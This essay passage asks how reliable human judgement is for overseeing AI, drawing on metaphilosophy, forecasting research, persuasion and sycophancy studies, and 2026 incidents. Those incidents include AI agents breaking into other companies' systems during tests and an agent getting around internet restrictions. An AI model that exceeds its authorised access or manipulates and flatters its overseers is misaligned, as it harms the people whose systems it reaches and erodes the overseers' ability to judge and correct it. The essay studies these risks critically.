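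Disagreement limits how reliable philosophers' judgement can be. If exactly one of the three theories of ethics is correct, at most 37% of the respondents favour it, whichever it is, so asking a philosopher at random would not be a good way to choose a theory for an AI to follow. This limit doesn't apply if each theory is partly right. The respondents also agreed more about the trolley cases than about the theories, which matters because an overseer may often need only a verdict on a particular action.

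The survey also covers only questions that are still part of philosophy. In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, one commenter says that philosophers are good at cutting manageable pieces out of big questions for other sciences to answer. Another calls philosophy the "mother" discipline from which more specialised fields separate. If they are right, judging philosophers only by the questions that remain tends to understate their success, because it leaves out the questions they helped other fields to answer.

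Philosophers may not be aiming at agreement. Beebee's *What is the point of philosophy?* defends what she calls equilibrism, the view that philosophers' common task is to find out which positions can withstand examination. On this view, three theories of ethics that have survived centuries of criticism would count as a success. An overseer who has to act on one of them would find this less useful than agreement, but she could still refuse any action that all three condemn.

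### Whether philosophical competence can be measured

The philosopher Toby Ord, in a reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, says he is very sympathetic to Dai's position but isn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. His doubt is reasonable, because it is unclear what people are being compared with, and there is no agreed set of correct answers to check them against. Chemistry has progressed faster than the study of free will, but it may be an easier subject. Counting the views of past philosophers that almost everyone now rejects, such as Aristotle's defence of slavery, assumes that present views are better, which is part of what the count is meant to establish.

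Stability is easier to measure, and the experiments on order and framing measure it. It is necessary for competence but far from sufficient, since someone who answers "no" to every question is perfectly stable.

Calibration might be measurable without knowing the correct answers. Suppose half of a group of philosophers are 90% sure that a certain claim is true and the other half are 90% sure that it is false. Only half of them can be right, so the group is overconfident. Dai's complaint that people don't realise how bad they are at philosophy may therefore be easier to test than his complaint that they are bad at it. The PhilPapers survey can't be used for this test because it recorded which answers people accepted or leaned towards, not how probable they thought those answers were.

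*Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay published by AI Impacts, suggests another partial measure. It treats wisdom as the ability to predict what will happen in the real world if an agent uses particular rules for planning and inference. Researchers could check such predictions against what happens, but this would not show which consequences are worth wanting.

Examiners would find it especially hard to test somebody who is better at philosophy than they are. Forethought, a research organisation, raised this problem about AI in a podcast episode. The episode also discussed how rejecting moral conclusions because they look weird could lock in something mediocre. For example, an examiner in 1700 might have failed a candidate for arguing that women should vote.

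The project of improving philosophical methods is similarly hard to define. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post, *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, complained that the concept is so broad that anybody who thinks hard enough about any problem will reach it. Dai does at least give a goal, which is to understand what people are doing in philosophy as well as they now understand what they are doing in mathematics or science. That goal is clear enough to work towards, though it would be hard to tell when somebody had reached it.

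### Three thousand years of progress

Ord is optimistic mainly because he thinks people have made dramatic moral progress over about three thousand years, often in very difficult circumstances and with very few people free to think about such questions. He thinks humanity should succeed if it avoids traps and allows enough time. Dai also places his main hope in this progress, although he finds it mysterious. Most philosophers who responded to the PhilPapers survey thought their field had made some progress, but they split fairly evenly between "a little" and "a lot".

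A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* gives a less flattering explanation, that technology made good behaviour easier and more rewarding. Rich people with machines have less use for slaves, and public figures on camera have more reason to appear kind. The commenter points to people who say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for why people campaigned against slavery while it was still profitable.

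Even if Ord is right, the progress came from many people correcting one another over centuries. Another commenter attributes it to a network of people with different blind spots. That record is weak evidence of whether a small team can make a good philosophical decision before a release date. It is a better reason to keep such decisions reversible than to trust the team.

### Computer science, evolved rules and the risks of more philosophy

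Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, thinks the problems are easier to solve than their history suggests. She told Dai that academic philosophers had lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science now provides them. She wants a theory of agents that covers values and decisions together, because she thinks neither makes much sense without the other. She also warns against being so sceptical that one rejects every useful idea while it is still half-formed.

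There is a good precedent for her view. Before the 1930s, "a procedure that can be carried out mechanically" was a vague idea. Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others then proposed very different definitions, which turned out to be equivalent. This convergence persuaded nearly everyone that the definitions captured the informal idea, although no proof can show that. Something similar might happen with manipulation, if researchers can define it in terms of what an agent knows and wants. It is harder to see how the developer could use a theory of agents to work out whether her system can suffer, or how much its suffering should count.

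A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* traces morality to the rules of tribes that survived, and concludes that there is nothing for moral theories to get wrong. He thinks these theories have problems because they only roughly summarize those rules. He accepts that his account is descriptive and doesn't establish what anyone ought to do, and that some philosophical questions remain open. But he thinks Dai should replace the claim that people lack a workable moral framework with a list of the specific questions they must answer before doing anything irreversible.

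That list would be useful to overseers, but the view doesn't make the entries any easier to resolve, because the evolved rules were for tribes of people and don't cover a mind that can be copied ten million times. Even if morality has no independent truth, whether such a mind feels anything also seems to be a question with an answer.

More philosophy can also do harm. Dai's own examples of plausible arguments that lead people astray are Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of rational self-interest, and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union. Slepnev's advice to let the instinct against killing override a theory is one safeguard against such arguments. Dai also accepts that overconfident researchers might spread a mistaken philosophical method.

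This is a serious objection to acting on a clever argument, but it isn't a reason to avoid philosophy altogether, because a developer who avoids it still has to decide what counts as manipulation. A more sensible precaution is to let unfamiliar arguments delay a drastic step but not justify one. Under that rule, an argument that the AI system might suffer would be enough to postpone the ten million conversations. Postponing them also has a downside if the test would have shown that the system was dangerous.

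## Whether people are competent at long-term strategy

Postponing a test is also a strategic choice, because the developer has to guess what she will know in a year and what her competitors will have built by then. Dai uses "grand strategy" to mean choosing aims and priorities at the highest level over long periods. He contrasts it with operational strategy, which serves an aim that somebody has already set. If a company has decided to release an AI system in October, working out how many testers to hire is operational. Grand strategy covers whether to build the system at all, what evidence would make the company stop, and whom to trust with the result.

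Most people who oversee AI never make decisions about long-term strategy, but a company's board, a regulator or a head of state may. People lower down can rarely repair mistakes made at that level. For example, if a government gives an obedient, well-tested system to a general who is planning a coup, the testers' good work makes the coup more likely to succeed.

### When experience makes people reliable

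Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

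Fire commanders usually consider only one plan, imagine carrying it out, and change it if they foresee a problem. This works because a burning building tends to give signs before it collapses, and a commander who misreads them soon finds out. Stock traders have no such signs to rely on, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that could predict its value.

The table applies the two conditions to four fields. Kahneman and Klein discuss the first three but not AI policy.

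| Field | Are there reliable cues? | Is there quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes. The rules never change, and masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns | Yes. A bad move often loses the game |
| Weather forecasting | Mostly. Temperature is easier to predict than hail | Yes. The forecaster often knows the next day |
| Geopolitics | Few, over long periods | No. Results come late and are open to interpretation |
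| AI policy | Some short-term trends, but nobody has built machines more capable than people before | Rarely. A pause that prevented a disaster may look the same as an unnecessary one |

Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent people from developing skill. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular environments because good moves reliably improve the chances of success, even though they sometimes fail. But poker players can learn from thousands of hands, and people won't get that much practice at deciding whether to build a superintelligence.

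People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An AI race could work similarly. If a company speeds up because it expects its rivals to, it gives them a reason to speed up and then sees its prediction come true.

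These conditions apply to intuition, so they don't rule out developing a good strategy by slower methods. A government can study past arms races, build models and pay outsiders to look for flaws in its plan. It still needs judgement to decide which precedent fits, and it may wait decades to learn whether it chose well.

### How well experts forecast politics

The best-known evidence on strategic judgement comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent nearly two decades collecting forecasts from political and economic experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events the experts were 90% confident of happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

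A gap of this size matters a lot in a plan with several steps. If a plan needs three independent predictions to come true and the planner is 90% sure of each, she will expect it to work 73% of the time. If each prediction has only a 70% chance of coming true, the plan will work 34% of the time.

Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's results to mean that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They ask how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how.

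That conclusion now looks too strong. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change, looking up to 25 years ahead. Their paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, measures error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

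| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always forecasting the actual average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The last column is a demanding comparison because nobody in 1988 knew what the average rate would be. Specialists on nuclear weapons easily beat that rate, and also beat the other forecasters. Specialists on borders did no better than other forecasters, and as forecasts extended further ahead, errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

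Only 47 people took part in the study, of whom 15 counted as nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. The researchers also chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a fair chance. So the study is evidence that some long-range questions are predictable, but it would be risky to assume that questions about AI are among them.

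Tetlock's later work shows how much people can improve. From 2011, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions, such as whether Chinese and Japanese forces would clash in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method for combining forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and did 60% better than a plain average of forecasts from untrained people working alone.

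Tetlock and colleagues credit better recruitment, training against biases, and teamwork or prediction markets with an advantage of roughly 10% each, and better statistics with another 35%. They also put the top 2% of each year's forecasters into elite groups. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these "superforecasters" stayed accurate for two years in a row, although some experts had predicted that they were just lucky and would fall back towards the average.

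### Forecasts of AI progress

Some superforecasters have been less successful at predicting AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. But both underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did.

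A more recent panel made a similar mistake. In FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems, already matching the forecast for 2030. The test's problems change, so later scores could be lower.

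Forecasts about AI are sometimes accurate, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On a fifth, which tests hacking skills, they were 20 percentage points too low. The post suggests that some forecasters relied on how hard the test looked rather than on the existing trend. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters also underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow in 2025 and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. These mistakes could affect a strategy more than a wrong benchmark forecast would, for example if a government counted on public pressure to restrain the companies.

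AI may soon be better than people at this kind of forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) says that the top human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat the AI systems by a large margin in four quarterly comparisons and were still ahead of every individual system in May 2026. According to a report that September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup. One season is a short record, and luck may have helped the AI win, but it is no longer safe to assume that people are better forecasters.

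### From a good forecast to a good strategy

A seasonal contest can score only questions that resolve within the season. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes a similar complaint, that the resolved questions in a benchmark for AI forecasters lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in pointing this out, but the complaint is reasonable.

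Older long-range forecasts don't show how well people can predict events ten or more years ahead. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review first published by the funder Open Philanthropy, examined such forecasts and found that many were too vague to score, some could be scored only with information that nobody could find, and few stated how confident the forecaster was.

Short-range forecasting skill is still some evidence of long-range skill. In Tetlock and Karvetski's study, accuracy fell more slowly as forecasts reached further ahead on the topic where specialists also had an advantage in the short run. So if a policymaker can't predict next year's AI systems, we have little reason to trust her predictions about 2040.

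Strategy also requires noticing which questions matter, which forecasting tournaments don't test because the organisers choose the questions. A company could accurately forecast when its rivals will release their next systems and still have a disastrous strategy because it never asked whether anyone can control those systems. Political experts may be better at this part of strategy, since Tetlock thinks they are very good at posing insightful questions and imagining possible futures, despite being poor forecasters.

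A strategist also has to compare possible actions, but can see the result of only the one taken. If a company pauses and no disaster follows, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened without the pause. Forecasters can practise on smaller decisions that many companies make, but not on the creation of the first superintelligence, which can happen only once.

Repeated risks cause a further problem. If a risk has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

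```
1 - (1 - f)^T
```

Suppose a company releases four systems a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. After ten years and 40 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 33%. A board that judges each release separately may approve all 40 because 1% seems low every time. Tetlock and colleagues describe the tendency to underestimate such cumulative risks as a well-replicated bias. People can avoid this mistake without unusual foresight if they know the formula for cumulative risk and think to use it.

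### Whether people know how bad they are

Dai claims that people are bad at strategy and don't notice that they are. Not noticing would make the problem much worse, because a board that knew its limits could choose cautious and reversible plans.

Kahneman and Klein give a reason to expect such overconfidence. A correct intuition feels the same as a mistaken one, and people's confidence often depends more on the consistency of their information than on its quality. People can also be skilled at one task but not at a closely related one. An engineer who regularly sees her predictions about training methods confirmed may feel just as sure when she predicts how a foreign government will react to her company's next system.

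People struggle to discover that they are overconfident unless many of their decisions are scored. Suppose a strategist is 90% confident in each of her decisions but is right only 70% of the time. After ten independent decisions, there is a 15% chance that she gets at least nine right, and so does not look overconfident. After 100, the chance that she gets at least 90 right is less than 1 in 100,000. A weather forecaster makes 100 forecasts in a few months, while a head of state may make fewer than ten comparable decisions about AI.

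People can learn to be well calibrated when someone scores their forecasts. The forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were about as well calibrated as weather forecasters, who are unusually good at it. Dai's charge is therefore too broad as a claim about human nature, but it seems right about people who set strategy and never get this feedback.

Dai's own examples are less convincing than this evidence. *The Long (Self-)Correction* offers FTX as overwhelming evidence of misplaced confidence, but a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in 2023, and someone who takes customers' money may be a good strategist with no scruples. Dai could reply that the fraud was a reckless bet on not being caught, and that many thoughtful people trusted Bankman-Fried. But those people were deceived, which is different from overrating their own strategy. FTX is better evidence that people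 are bad at deciding whom to trust, which is also a strategic decision.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a better example for judging competence at long-term strategy, because nobody accuses it of deceiving its supporters. Its founders set out in 2000 to create a friendly, self-improving AI as fast as they could, assuming that a system smarter than people would also be more moral. They dropped this assumption around 2003, but for about another decade the organisation kept open the possibility that it or a similar team would build the first such system and use it to make the world safe.

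Dai had argued against the plan since 2004. He thinks a small team working quickly and in secret could easily miss a fatal flaw. Cryptographers, by comparison, publish their security proofs for the whole field to attack, yet they sometimes discover years later that a "provably secure" system is insecure because its proof relied on a false assumption. He also thinks people tend to see themselves as careful and their rivals as reckless, so almost any team could persuade itself that it should win the race.

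The plan had a defensible rationale. If somebody was going to build a superintelligence anyway, it might be better for a team that understood the danger to do it first. One defender argues that every plausible plan was difficult, and that MIRI could try to solve the problem and not build anything if it failed. Another doubts that the attempt sped up the race much. He thinks publicity about the power of AI probably did more, and the same publicity helped create the field of AI safety.

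These are good replies to the claim that the plan was foolish, but the promise not to build without a solution depends on recognising one. A team that overrated its own philosophy or engineering would think it had a solution when it didn't. MIRI later changed course, and by 2023 its priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. That counts in favour of its judgement, although the change took two decades and came partly because the technical work had gone badly.

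Dai's verdict on MIRI is also a strategic judgement that nobody can score. If people are as bad at strategy as he says, he should also be cautious about his own preference for a long pause. A pause has the advantage that people can end it if it proves to be a mistake, but a less careful group may have taken the lead by then.

Another objection comes from a commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a post that proposes making AI better at strategy. The commenter says that plenty of people realise that building superintelligence now is not the best idea, but they can't coordinate the world. If this is right, what people say about AI strategy may be a much better reference standard than what they do. For example, an AI trained on companies' decisions would learn to race, but it might learn to slow down if it were trained on their employees' private advice instead.

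### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Events at AI companies between July and September 2026 offer a test of strategic competence, because the people in charge had to decide quickly whether to stop. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

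The companies had known about the general danger for some time. In February, OpenAI began treating one of its models as highly capable in cybersecurity, as a precaution. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, the most serious one, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

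On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

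On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced a much wider pause, covering other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

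On a favourable reading, people corrected themselves. OpenAI identified its agents' role within a week of the attack's end, gave up training time despite intense commercial competition, and responded to the September incident within five days. The best evidence is that OpenAI shelved the newer model in response to warning signs in its own tests, before the public could use it.

On a less favourable reading, the companies acted only after their systems had harmed somebody. OpenAI already considered its models dangerous enough to need special precautions, yet its tests let agents reach another company's systems. It announced the August pause 29 days after learning of its agents' role. The next serious failure came 23 days after it restarted its largest run. Even the decision to shelve a model came after a summer of incidents, so it may not show what the company would have done without them.

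Both readings fit the dates, but they describe different abilities. A break-in is a clear signal that arrives within days, so we would expect people to learn from it under Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Deciding in advance whether to build such agents is much closer to grand strategy, and the less favourable reading seems more accurate for that decision. The pauses are encouraging evidence that people can stop when the damage is visible and limited, but only weak evidence that they would stop in time if the first clear signal were a catastrophe.

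The companies' leaders may also have understood the danger better than their decisions suggest. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Anthropic still released a new model ten days later. The companies may have failed to coordinate, with neither willing to slow down unless the other did, or neither leader may have thought the danger serious enough to justify stopping alone. An enforceable agreement binding both companies would help to distinguish these explanations, because a leader who kept going only because of competition would have no reason to resist it.

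## How AI systems change the people who judge them

People who judge AI systems also talk to them, read their reports and take their advice, and any of this can change how they judge. Flaws in human judgement do less damage when they are stable, because a developer can measure them and allow for them. That is much harder when the AI being judged can change the reviewers' judgement. If reviewers approve more of an AI's work in June than in January, the work may have improved, or their judgement may have changed.

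### Two explanations for a rise in approval

Suppose reviewers who use a system every day approved 60% of its work in January and approve 80% in June. To find out why, the developer sets aside some unreviewed work from January and mixes it with work from June. She hides the dates and gives the mixture to the regular reviewers and to similar people who have had no contact with the system. The results (invented for this example) are:

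| | Approve of January's work | Approve of June's work |
|---|---|---|
| People with no contact | 60% | 65% |
| Regular reviewers, judging in June | 75% | 80% |

The newcomers' approval rate is 5 points higher for June's work, so about 5 of the 20 points come from a change in the work. The regular reviewers' rate is 15 points above the newcomers' in both months, so the other 15 points come from a change in the reviewers.

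The reviewers may have changed for the better, for example by learning to recognise good work that looks odd to a newcomer. The developer can check by adding pieces with known flaws. If regular reviewers pass more of these than newcomers do, their judgement has probably got worse. The comparison would still miss work that fools people on first reading, as the trained programs did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It also gets harder to run as fewer people remain who have never used a similar AI.

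### Corruption by accident and on purpose

In 2018 Dai described two ways AI could corrupt people's values, one of them unintentional. A well-meaning AI could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can keep up, or invent pleasures far harder to resist than today's video games and social media. An AI that tries to find out what a person most wants may search through so many options that it finds one that exploits a quirk in her judgement, much as an attacker searches for an image that fools a classifier. If she asks it for a moral argument, it may also write one that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

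Even a well-intentioned AI may change the people who judge it. Dai points out that such an AI may face choices it can't make without a person's guidance, and may not know how to ask without influencing the answer. It may corrupt the person it is trying to serve if it isn't cautious enough, but it will achieve little if it is too cautious.

The second problem is deliberate manipulation. If many AIs serve different owners, each owner has a reason to use her AI to shift other people's values in her favour. Dai thinks attack may be easier than defence because its success is easier to measure. An AI that recruits people to a cause can count its converts and learn from every attempt. A defending AI has to separate manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how anyone would score that. A person could block all outside messages, including those from friends who might be repeating what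 an AI told them, but she would then stop learning from other people. That loss matters much more to people who want to improve their values than to people who are certain of them, so Dai expects people with simple, fixed values to have the advantage.

The asymmetry seems plausible for moral and political questions. It is weaker for factual ones, where a defending AI can learn from claims that people have already checked.

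Other researchers mostly accepted that the problem existed but disagreed about whether it was part of alignment. Shah said that people who plan to improve safety step by step, as AI gets more capable, can leave the problem for later. He also saw deliberate manipulation as one case of a wider problem, that competing AIs can do harm even if each is aligned with its owner. He would rather prevent the competition than look for a defence. Dai replied that AIs might solve the wider problem by merging, but that the terms of a merger would depend on how much power each side already had, and that manipulation gives more power to people with simple values.

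Christiano works on intent alignment, which aims at an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. He agreed that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values, but treated this as a separate problem with different solutions. Dai preferred an older and broader sense of alignment, in which a fully aligned AI can assess what is really valuable. The choice of definition matters less than what a developer claims by calling a system aligned, since a system can be aligned in Christiano's sense and still leave its operator with worse judgement than before.

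Another researcher in the discussion had already used the term "corrupt states" in work on reinforcement learning to describe states where an AI can no longer rely on the feedback it gets. The researcher counted failures of judgement in situations that people can't comprehend as a special case. The idea gives designers a definite goal, which is to build an AI that avoids states where its overseer's approval is no longer informative. The AI would have to recognise those states in advance, without using the approval it would get in them.

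People can often identify a bad influence later, or in somebody else. A member of a cult may see nothing wrong while her sister does. One commenter left out this possibility when suggesting that the problem is either hopeless, because people can never identify the influences that would corrupt them, or imaginary, because people can identify them and are therefore already safe. Dai gave cults and conspiracy theories as examples of humans getting past one another's defences, and expected those defences to fail more often against a stronger persuader. Shah was somewhat more hopeful, because explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those it evolved in.

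### How persuasive AI already is

AI systems can now persuade people more effectively than humans can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

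The human persuaders were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had good reasons to try hard, since they chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the 56, 43 later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

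| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

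In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. In the first experiment, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate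 (a correlation of 0.05).

Among participants who rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate follow-up, the effect on donations was no longer detectable. But these participants had only brief contact with the AI. An overseer may deal with the same system every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

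Hackenburg and colleagues tested online survey takers rather than trained overseers. The participants discussed questions without a correct answer and were not asked to catch mistakes. An auditor has training, records to consult and colleagues to ask. The AIs also had instructions to persuade, which a system under audit normally would not have. The debaters' defeat shows that experts struggle to match an AI at persuading others, but it does not show how well experts resist being persuaded by one. The nearest evidence is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). Knowledge may therefore give some protection, but probably not much.

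### What flattery does to users

An AI can also change people by agreeing with them, without introducing any new idea. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI instructed either to approve of their conduct or to condemn it. On seven-point scales, people who got approval rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends than people who got condemnation. They also trusted the AI more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

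In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. The participants did not know about this judgement. It served as an outside verdict from people who had never talked to the AI, although it reflects the norms of one website. Reading a flattering reply shifted participants' own judgements away from that verdict. Telling them that an AI had written the reply did not prevent this, even though they trusted it less than a reply they believed a person had written.

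Cheng and colleagues did not compare their groups with people who talked to a neutral AI or to no one. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the condemning AI, which could persuade people to apologize when they don't owe an apology.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group with no AI and got a more reassuring result. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to flatter them more, or decided without a chat.

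The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more flattering version did less to bring choices together, but it didn't drive them significantly further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people's choices further apart.

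The two studies are compatible. A flattering adviser may still mention something the user has overlooked, which is easier with an investment than with a quarrel, where the AI has only the user's account. The strength of the flattery also matters. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations about politics. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on people's attitudes in that study, while models instructed to flatter or to challenge sometimes did.

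Users can prefer a less accurate AI system even when it hasn't changed their opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one model with several sets of instructions. In automated tests where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time and the default version 59.6%. But people who discussed policy or worked on emails with the accurate version found it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the default. How often people changed their opinions and how well they wrote did not differ significantly between the versions. A developer who relied on satisfaction would choose the less accurate version. The likely reason people preferred the default is that they dislike contradiction, not that the AI changed their judgement.

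### Reports of delusion

News stories and lawsuits have linked chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide. These cases are serious, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of their paper, called such cases "isolated media reports". A report about one person can't show whether the chatbot caused a delusion, made an existing one worse or merely featured in it. Journalists also mostly hear about the most striking cases.

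Coincidence alone would also produce many such stories. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. If one in 10,000 of them developed a delusion each year for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, that would be 90,000 people, and some would discuss the delusion with it.

Sycophancy is a plausible mechanism, however. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical argument by Kartik Chandra and colleagues that a sycophantic chatbot could drive even a perfectly rational person to delusion. In a simpler example, suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, and believes a chatbot is twice as likely to agree if this is true as if it is false. If he treats each agreement as separate evidence, each one doubles the odds, so after five the odds are 32 to 1, or about 97%. But if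 the chatbot would have agreed whether or not it was true, he has learned nothing and should still be at 50%. An overseer who keeps asking a system to confirm her opinion of its work could make the same mistake.

This shows that such a spiral is possible, but not how common it is. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) comes closer to testing the mechanism, with an experiment that recruited 557 people to look for a hidden rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence that AI may strengthen people's tendency to interpret information in favour of what they already believe, a much milder effect than a clinical delusion.

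### Good arguments and shielded overseers

AI can also change people for the better. A reviewer who changes her mind because an AI finds a real error in her reasoning becomes a more reliable standard. The gain in accuracy that Conlon and Schwardmann measured is an example. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories and another in which AI convinced people to believe in them, so the outcome depends on what the AI argues for.

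Developers can shield overseers from some of this influence. A reviewer could record her verdict before she reads the system's defence of its own work. The developer could also limit how much the system writes and how quickly. In the persuasion experiments, such limits reduced the AI's effect from about 14 points to about 10, but the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

Adding reviewers doesn't remove errors they all share. Shah mentioned that an image designed to fool one classifier tends to fool others too, and a persuasive argument may likewise convince a whole panel. Isolating reviewers more strictly from the system would be safer, but reviewers who can't question it about its work will also understand that work less well.

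### Telling persuasion from manipulation

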